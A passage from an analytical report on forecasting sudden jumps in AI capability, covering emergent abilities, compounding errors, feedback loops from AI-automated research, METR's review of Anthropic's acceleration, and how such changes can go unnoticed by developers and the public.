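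The hazard rate may only appear to decline. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard rate, can produce the same curves. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from easy ones, so the average hazard seems to fall. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data and found no evidence of a real decline.

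Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. The test was a chain of small sums, each using the previous answer. An open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 sums right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48. A second model showed a larger gap. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were small models on an artificial task, but the result is a reason not to treat a long task as a series of short ones. It also suggests that better handling of long inputs could improve a model's performance on every long task at once.

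### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about compounding in a different setting. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

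A model's failure at a task can mislead people about what a larger model of the same kind could do. Even at its full size of 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM, with the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

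In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps could be a mirage created by the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the probabilities a model gives to the correct pieces of text improve smoothly. A sum with a five-digit answer is like the 100-step task, because the model must get every digit right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%.

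Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that small models were already giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they also saw sharp transitions on tasks where the model only had to choose among given answers, without having to get a chain of steps right.

Later experiments showed that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on two sets of exam questions. This probability stayed at chance level and then rose sharply, just as the ordinary score did. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same on two benchmarks. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language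 Models* (2025), also concluded that some jumps remain.

Snell and colleagues also raised a more practical objection, that the pass-or-fail result is often the one people care about. A company gains little from an agent that gets 90% of the way through moving a database and then corrupts it. Even when a smooth measure exists, a forecaster has to know what value of it corresponds to success, and before any model has succeeded, there are no successes to work that out from.

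Chance in training also affects how sudden an ability looks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models of the same size that differed only in their random starting conditions. On an addition task, they split into a group that could handle longer sums and one that could not. Someone who trains one model at each size might see a smooth curve, or a leap if the next model happens to fall into the better group.

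*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of a small open model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some runs of the smaller sizes never succeeded, while every run of the two largest did. Success came abruptly, when certain attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to use, learned the right pattern. Copying the patterns of 16 heads into the last version saved before the change gave that version most of the ability.

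Some abilities of small models do appear suddenly, and the way they are scored doesn't explain the suddenness. It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier agents, because a long software job requires many abilities as small as these.

### Predicting a transition before it happens

Forecasters could cope with sharp transitions if they could predict them from another measure. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored alike whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths problems, scores were no better than random guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then they climbed.

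Developers can forecast loss fairly well, so if they knew the loss threshold for an ability, they could roughly predict when a model would gain it. But Du and colleagues could find their threshold only because some of their models had already crossed it.

Snell and colleagues tried to find the threshold in advance. They fine-tuned models that still scored at chance, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss, when they were still weaker overall, and more examples raised the threshold further. The researchers measured how the threshold shifted with the number of examples, then extrapolated back to estimate it for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

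They fitted this relationship to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the method worked when the ability would still take 4.3 times as much training compute to appear. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two benchmarks.

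The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on current trends, training compute will grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030. At that rate, nearly fourfold a year, the method would have given only six to thirteen months' warning. Snell and colleagues contrast the method with OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which predicted performance from models with a thousandth of the compute, but only for abilities that smaller models already showed to some degree.

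Both methods also depend on pretraining, which has become a greater weakness since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

Sudden improvement is only one way that predictions for specific tasks go wrong. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to extrapolate, or rose suddenly. The test set-up also mattered. Performance on a test called CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such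 as the number of answer choices.

Some of the difficulty comes from careless experiments on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) couldn't see a scaling law for loss when they tried only 4 training configurations at each model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. For specific tasks, they say that better metrics reduce irregular behaviour but don't eliminate it, and they don't claim that trying more configurations solves the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls reliable prediction of task performance an unsolved challenge.

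The most precise forecasts so far come from watching for an internal precursor during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. This ability depends on a simpler component that forms first and looks at the previous word. The component's appearance gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn the ability equally well, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

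Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on new models. Its predicted intervals were correct for all 10 models with a changed design and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. But in another language, where the precursor was useful for a different purpose, it raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could never develop. Adding a second signal removed those false alarms. The method works only if researchers already know which components an ability depends on, and nobody has identified those components for running a software project.

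### When one skill is missing

The 100-step example assumes that all steps are alike. Agents are usually better at some skills than others, and a single weak skill can keep their overall success rate low. Suppose a type of job requires five skills, all of which must work for the job to succeed. An agent has four of them at 60% reliability and the fifth at 5%, so it completes 0.6% of jobs. Its developer spends a year raising the first four to 95%, and the agent still completes only 4%. When the fifth skill also reaches 95%, the figure jumps to 77%.

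Most of the progress behind that leap came in the year when little seemed to change. If the fifth skill had improved first, with the others still at 60%, success would have reached only 12%. The leap also affects every job that needs the fifth skill, so an agent can suddenly become able to do many more tasks, including some that nobody had thought to test. Long tasks are especially prone to such leaps because they have more points at which a missing skill can cause failure.

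Reasoning before answering was a skill of this kind. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of adding numbers when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could carry out more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Repairing mistakes could be another such skill. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in long workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. Such lists go out of date quickly, though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date.

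Gaining a missing skill could also explain changes too fast for compounding alone. If errors halve every four months, an agent needs more than a year to go from 10% to 80% success, but OpenAI's models went from never passing the British network test to always passing it within about five months. A much faster fall in the error rate would explain that change equally well.

Testers can look for a bottleneck by recording where each run fails. If most runs fail at the same point, one weakness may account for most of the failures. These records don't show how the agent would do after that point, so a better test is to supply the missing piece and let it continue. Zhao did this with the chain of sums, giving the model the correct 24th answer and asking it to carry on. The model handled the remaining 24 sums about as well as it had handled a task of only 24 sums. Fine-tuning and copying attention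 patterns also supply something the model lacks, which shows what the rest of it can already do.

A tester could fix the one mistake that usually ends an agent's run, or give the agent the password it fails to find. If the success rate then rises from 4% to 80%, a jump is likely once a model learns to do that part without help. If it rises only to 10%, other weaknesses remain and progress will probably be more gradual. This method works only for weaknesses that testers have identified, and a model may also have abilities that the tests don't reveal.

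### What experts still dispute

Bengio and colleagues say researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities, or at what point the returns from more computing power will start to shrink. They note that scaling laws have held across models that differ in size by a factor of a million, but describe these laws as observed patterns that may not hold beyond the range seen so far. The laws also predict technical measures rather than usefulness. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

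The report sets out four paths to 2030, developed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and treats them all as plausible. Progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work. In the first path, progress stalls after 2025, and the record scores of 2026 are strong evidence against that timing. The scores are less informative about the other three, which differ mainly in whether developers can overcome weaknesses such as poor learning on the job. If one of those weaknesses is a bottleneck, a period of slow progress could end abruptly once developers overcome it.

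Experts also disagree about how quickly organisations will adopt new abilities. Some expect adoption to speed up once firms see clear gains, as it did with coding assistants, which became widespread among programmers within one to four years. Others think that organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology is. Medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often takes another three to five years to reach wide use. If the second group is right, even a sudden gain in ability would spread gradually through most of the economy. But an AI company using agents for its own research faces few of those delays.

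## How AI that does AI research can speed up progress

AI companies use agents in their own research, so each generation helps build the next. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies publish the share of their research and development that AI performs. Anthropic put the share led by Claude at 26% in September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

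AI that does AI research creates a feedback loop. AI labour raises research output, the research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI labour cheaper or more capable. Progress could then keep accelerating, or it could get a modest boost that fades as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

### The loop as an equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research improves a technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a version of it for technology in general. For AI software, it can be written as:

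growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software quality, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. R is research effort, and α sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of software improvement, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts A's growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

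When people do all the research, better software does little to increase R. Companies have to keep adding staff and computing power just to stop progress from slowing. Cotra argues that they kept it steady this way before AI contributed much.

AI labour is different because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of chips is fixed, and doubling A doubles the amount of AI labour. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

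growth rate of A = α × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, software improves at a constant exponential rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. The table shows one case where growth accelerates and one where it slows, both with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| Doubling of software quality | Accelerating (β = 0.5) | Fading (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
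| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| All five | 34 months | 135 months |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so something must slow the process before then. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that frictions in natural systems typically slow such growth into an S-curve. It adds that nobody knows when those frictions would start to matter for AI research.

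Better software may also produce more or less AI labour than the simple version assumes. If a 1% improvement in A yields s% more labour, growth accelerates only if s × λ exceeds β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two sources of extra labour. Efficiency gains get more AI research out of the same chips, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra copies of an AI help little with tasks the AI can't do. If human-only tasks take up a tenth of research time and nothing can replace them, research can speed up at most tenfold, but halving their share raises that limit to twentyfold.

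### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and software cannot produce more chips by itself. The simplest way to include this is to treat research effort as a product of labour L and experiment compute K:

R = L^γ × K^(1−γ)

If K is fixed and labour is proportional to software quality, growth accelerates only when γ × λ exceeds β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests 0.7 for γ, based on labour's share of research spending in American data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested 0.55.

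In the accelerating case above, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last if γ is 0.7, and 97% as long if γ is 0.55. If γ is 0.45, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop slows down. A modest disagreement about the importance of experiments can therefore change whether a forecast shows the loop accelerating.

This formula still assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general one, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function, drops that assumption:

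R = [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

L and K are measured relative to their starting levels, and a is the initial weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ = 1, the formula is the same as the previous one. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however much labour a company adds. The table shows how much extra labour raises research effort when compute is fixed and a is 0.55.

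| Substitution between labour and compute | 4 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 2.1 times the effort | 3.5 | 12.6 | no ceiling |
| σ = 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 24 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| σ = 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| σ near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart until labour has grown a lot, so a company could see large benefits from AI researchers for some time and still be approaching a ceiling.

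Estimates of σ contradict each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it with two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not stop the loop. Their alternative model accounts for the growing cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, and gives an estimate of σ close to zero. They also had limited data on research compute and wages.

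Their models differ in whether small experiments are good enough. If an idea that works in a small model usually works in a large one, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute. If many ideas have to be tried near full size, the tests need more compute with every new generation. A company with ten times the compute can run no more full-scale experiments than before if each one also needs ten times as much.

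Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the compute needed to run the AI researchers, the compute for training new models, a shortage of data, and human labour for tasks that AI cannot do. Some of these limits change over time. Kwa (2026) estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would increase research input about 1.6-fold a year under Greenblatt's formula. But compute was already growing under the old trend, so it would help explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

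### Why staff can speed up more than progress

In a company survey in March 2026, the median Anthropic employee reported that AI had multiplied their output by four. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview put the speedup in overall progress at well under two times. Both figures could be right, because making a better model depends on several things besides each employee's output.

People may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa cites an earlier METR study in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. This was partly because the developers were inexperienced with the tools, and inexperience is less of a problem at Anthropic.

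Coding is also only part of research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if coding used to take half their time and AI helped with nothing else, their research output would have risen by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. Some of the new code is probably wordier or less useful than the old, so he prefers an estimate of about 2.5. He also argues that the rest of the job was not a strict bottleneck, because if it had been, rational researchers would have had no reason to produce more than about twice as much code.

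Even a genuine fourfold gain in labour would run into the need for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, algorithms would improve about 2.1 times as fast:

4^0.55 ≈ 2.1

Better algorithms are in turn only one source of better models. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in computing power at 3.75-fold a year, from better hardware and higher spending, and the growth in algorithmic efficiency at threefold. Speeding up only the algorithms gives:

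(ln 3.75 + 2.1 × ln 3) / (ln 3.75 + ln 3) ≈ 1.5

On these assumptions, making every researcher four times as productive makes overall progress only one and a half times as fast.

Cotra estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of overall progress. She thinks algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labour because the easier ideas run out sooner, so she puts the total at roughly ten times. Kwa applies Greenblatt's exponent directly to overall progress and gets only 3.5 times.

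A tenfold gain in this sense means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would have to coordinate and often duplicate work. Anthropic's staff have informally reported roughly twelvefold gains from internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. However, such reports have the same weakness as the survey.

Anthropic has not published how it converts staff productivity into progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers whether the company expects progress to double only when the productivity figure from its staff survey reaches 40. That could be reasonable if the survey mostly captures impressions, but the survey would then be a poor way to track the feedback loop. The article asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it.

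### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

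METR found that AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval leaves out considerable uncertainty from the choice of method.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a reason to trust the comparison among Anthropic's models more. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

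METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says this is very uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks factors besides AI probably contributed to it.

The true acceleration could be larger if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than METR believes, or smaller if the earlier period was unusually slow. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they mostly cover well-specified tasks, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up by a different amount.

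AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

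### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

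Greenblatt's formula shows why the share falls so much. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI would still have prompted the company to buy the extra compute. But if each turn of the loop needs more chips, the loop can go no faster than the company can obtain them, so Tadepalli's argument matters more for future acceleration than for explaining the past year.

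Another explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up was a delayed version of one OpenAI had earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, which the public index also shows. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so the same training methods could have caused both, reaching Anthropic a year later.

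This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when all developers are included. It is harder to reconcile with METR's 80%, but METR based that judgment partly on evidence outsiders cannot see. Future scores should help test this explanation. If Anthropic was catching up on training methods, its rate of progress should now stay roughly constant. If AI labour is the main cause, the rate should keep rising, and OpenAI's should rise for a second time as its own agents take on more research.

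### The case for a rapid loop and the case for bottlenecks

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages to see which ones the new evidence affects. He was most impressed by how much research labour Anthropic gained from a moderate improvement in its models, which suggests a high s. He also raised, though by less, his estimate of what extra labour can achieve without extra compute. He only slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research effort produces.

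Davidson concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which faster labour makes little difference unless compute also speeds up. Whether he is right depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI alone raised overall progress to 1.8 times its old rate, the growth figures from Genewein and colleagues imply that algorithms improved about 2.8 times as fast because of AI. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could multiply research effort by at most 2.2, so the 2.8 figure would rule out a bottleneck that tight. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the figure for algorithms falls to 2.1, and the bottleneck remains possible. These calculations assume that λ is 1 and ignore that ideas get harder to find.

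Davidson still thinks compute bottlenecks are plausible later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers cannot find or use them without bigger training runs. He expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never becomes self-accelerating.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on such limits. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself over many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He does not rule this out, but considers the evidence too weak to justify high confidence in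 it.

Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a great deal afterwards. Once that happens, he expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of training data, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil objects that this assumes the feedback loop will be strong enough to remove its own bottlenecks.

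Erdil's two figures are more compatible than they may seem. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation, his forecast implies that the chance of full automation rises by about ten percentage points a year until 2029, then by less than three a year until 2040. He expects either a fast feedback loop soon or a much longer wait. Both men agreed that a 20% chance is already high enough to require a serious plan.

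The measured acceleration is good evidence that AI labour now matters, and it makes very tight bottlenecks less likely. It is much weaker evidence that λ exceeds β by enough to keep the loop accelerating, because progress could also speed up once in a loop that later fades. The data alone therefore don't justify Kokotajlo's confidence, while Erdil's 20% allows that METR's redacted evidence may be as strong as METR suggests.

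### Whether the loop produces a jump

In the basic model of the feedback loop, software improves at a faster rate, but its quality still rises continuously from its current level. Even in the accelerating case, the second doubling takes more than eight months. Genewein and colleagues likewise think the future may look more like a series of large changes than a single step when human-level AI arrives.

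The Anthropic data may contain both a jump and a faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, although the public scores had looked like a one-off jump at Mythos Preview. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits them well. If there was such a jump, a forecaster who attributes the whole rise to a faster trend would expect too much from later models.

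Automation could also change the rate of progress abruptly. If one essential part of the research still needs people, research might speed up several-fold soon after AI learns to do that part too. The trend in scores would bend sharply, though the first model after the bend could still score close to the old trend.

AI that does AI research could also make true jumps more frequent. If big discoveries depend on the amount of research rather than the passage of time, doubling the pace of research would make them happen twice as often. A 15% yearly chance of a five-month jump would become 28%, and a 50% chance would become 75%.

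Gaps between releases can also make a faster trend look like a jump to outsiders. Erdil describes a software-only explosion as roughly ten years of progress in six months. If a company released nothing during those six months, its next model would be about nine and a half years ahead of the earlier trend, although its own researchers would have seen the progress as it happened.

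## How a jump could go unnoticed

Some groups are more likely to miss a jump than others because they have less access to the models. The public can test only the models that companies release. Outside evaluators see what a company agrees to show them, and governments see what the law requires companies to disclose or what companies volunteer. Developers see the most, but even they learn what a model can do only by testing or using it.

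### Models used inside a company

Staff at AI companies use new models for weeks or months before customers do, and some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release it.

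Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the pace of progress, because they kept improving at the faster rate. The public models alone had suggested that pattern.

METR could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline because it knew when each became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders usually know only the launch date, which depends on safety testing, spare computing power and commercial plans.

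If every model comes out four months after staff get it, outsiders see the true rate of progress four months late. The rate itself becomes misleading when the delay changes:

public rate = internal rate × (1 − months of delay added per month)

Suppose a company's internal progress doubles in speed while its release delay grows by half a month every month. The public then sees progress at 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 times the old rate. After a year, the company's staff have seen two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the public has seen one, so a chart of public releases shows no acceleration. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if stronger models undergo longer safety testing.

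### What Anthropic published and what METR read

Secrecy can also hide the size of a publicly known change. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

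METR read the private version as well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

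At 1.97 times the old pace, a year brings as much progress as 23.6 months did before, only 11 days short of the 24 months at the twofold threshold. An acceleration of 1.2 is also below the threshold, but it brings only 14.4 months of progress. Readers of the public report could not tell which of these situations Anthropic was in.

The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company had some reason to think was too high. But anyone using the report to decide how urgently to prepare needed to know how close the threshold was.

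METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought the company might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, so the dispute was about how to describe a borderline case. In an earlier dispute, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

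METR published a companion assessment of Anthropic's acceleration alongside the review, and secrecy was a bigger obstacle there. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but redactions removed most of its best evidence. They covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence it had seen, so readers know what kinds are missing.

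Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though outsiders often need the same details to judge whether the acceleration will last. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

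The terms of access limited what METR could find. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it could easily have missed an ability that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

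The findings surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. But Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a system card about six weeks earlier, so secrecy only partly explains the surprise.

### When the developer notices late

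A doubling in the pace of progress, even one that Anthropic only expects, crosses the company's threshold for automated research if further acceleration seems likely to follow. A single model could also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Zinner compared three versions of a paragraph on this subject in Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for later models rather than its current models' results.

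A day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

The admission of 2 November is the best evidence that a developer can miss a change in its own progress. It concerns a faster trend, which is harder to spot than a single jump. Staff notice a strong new model as soon as they test it, but they need several models to establish a new rate of progress, and by then the research behind those models is already done.

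Developers can also overlook things they meant to check. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic failed to run its biological-weapons filters on 133 million chats with contractors and did not notice the gap sooner. A missing filter is a different problem from an unmeasured ability, but the case shows that a routine check can fail for eleven months even in a company that takes the risk seriously.

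A threshold based on expectations lets a company act before its benchmark scores confirm the change, but outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it. Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, so anyone who did not follow the filings could have missed the news.

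Nearly four months passed between 15 July and the filing of 10 November. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, it made as much progress before telling the public as would previously have taken almost eight months. If it crossed later, as most of the researchers thought, the delay was shorter.

### Abilities that tests fail to bring out

A model may also have a hidden ability, which is one that tests did not bring out. The testers may have used a poor prompt, given the model the wrong tools or not fine-tuned it. Ability can then appear to jump without any new model.

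Some of the measured gains are very large. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, which raised an OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. Two years later, John Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent, an interface that lets a model search, edit and run code. GPT-4 Turbo fixed about 12.5% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark with this interface, compared with 1.3% when it received relevant files and had to write the fix without exploring the code or running anything.

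Fine-tuning can reveal abilities too, as it did in the experiments by Snell and colleagues. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed many such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of them improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done, and a few by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. With computing power growing 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the rates from Genewein and colleagues, the two improvements are worth:

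ln 5 / ln(3.75 × 3) ≈ 0.67 years, or 8 months

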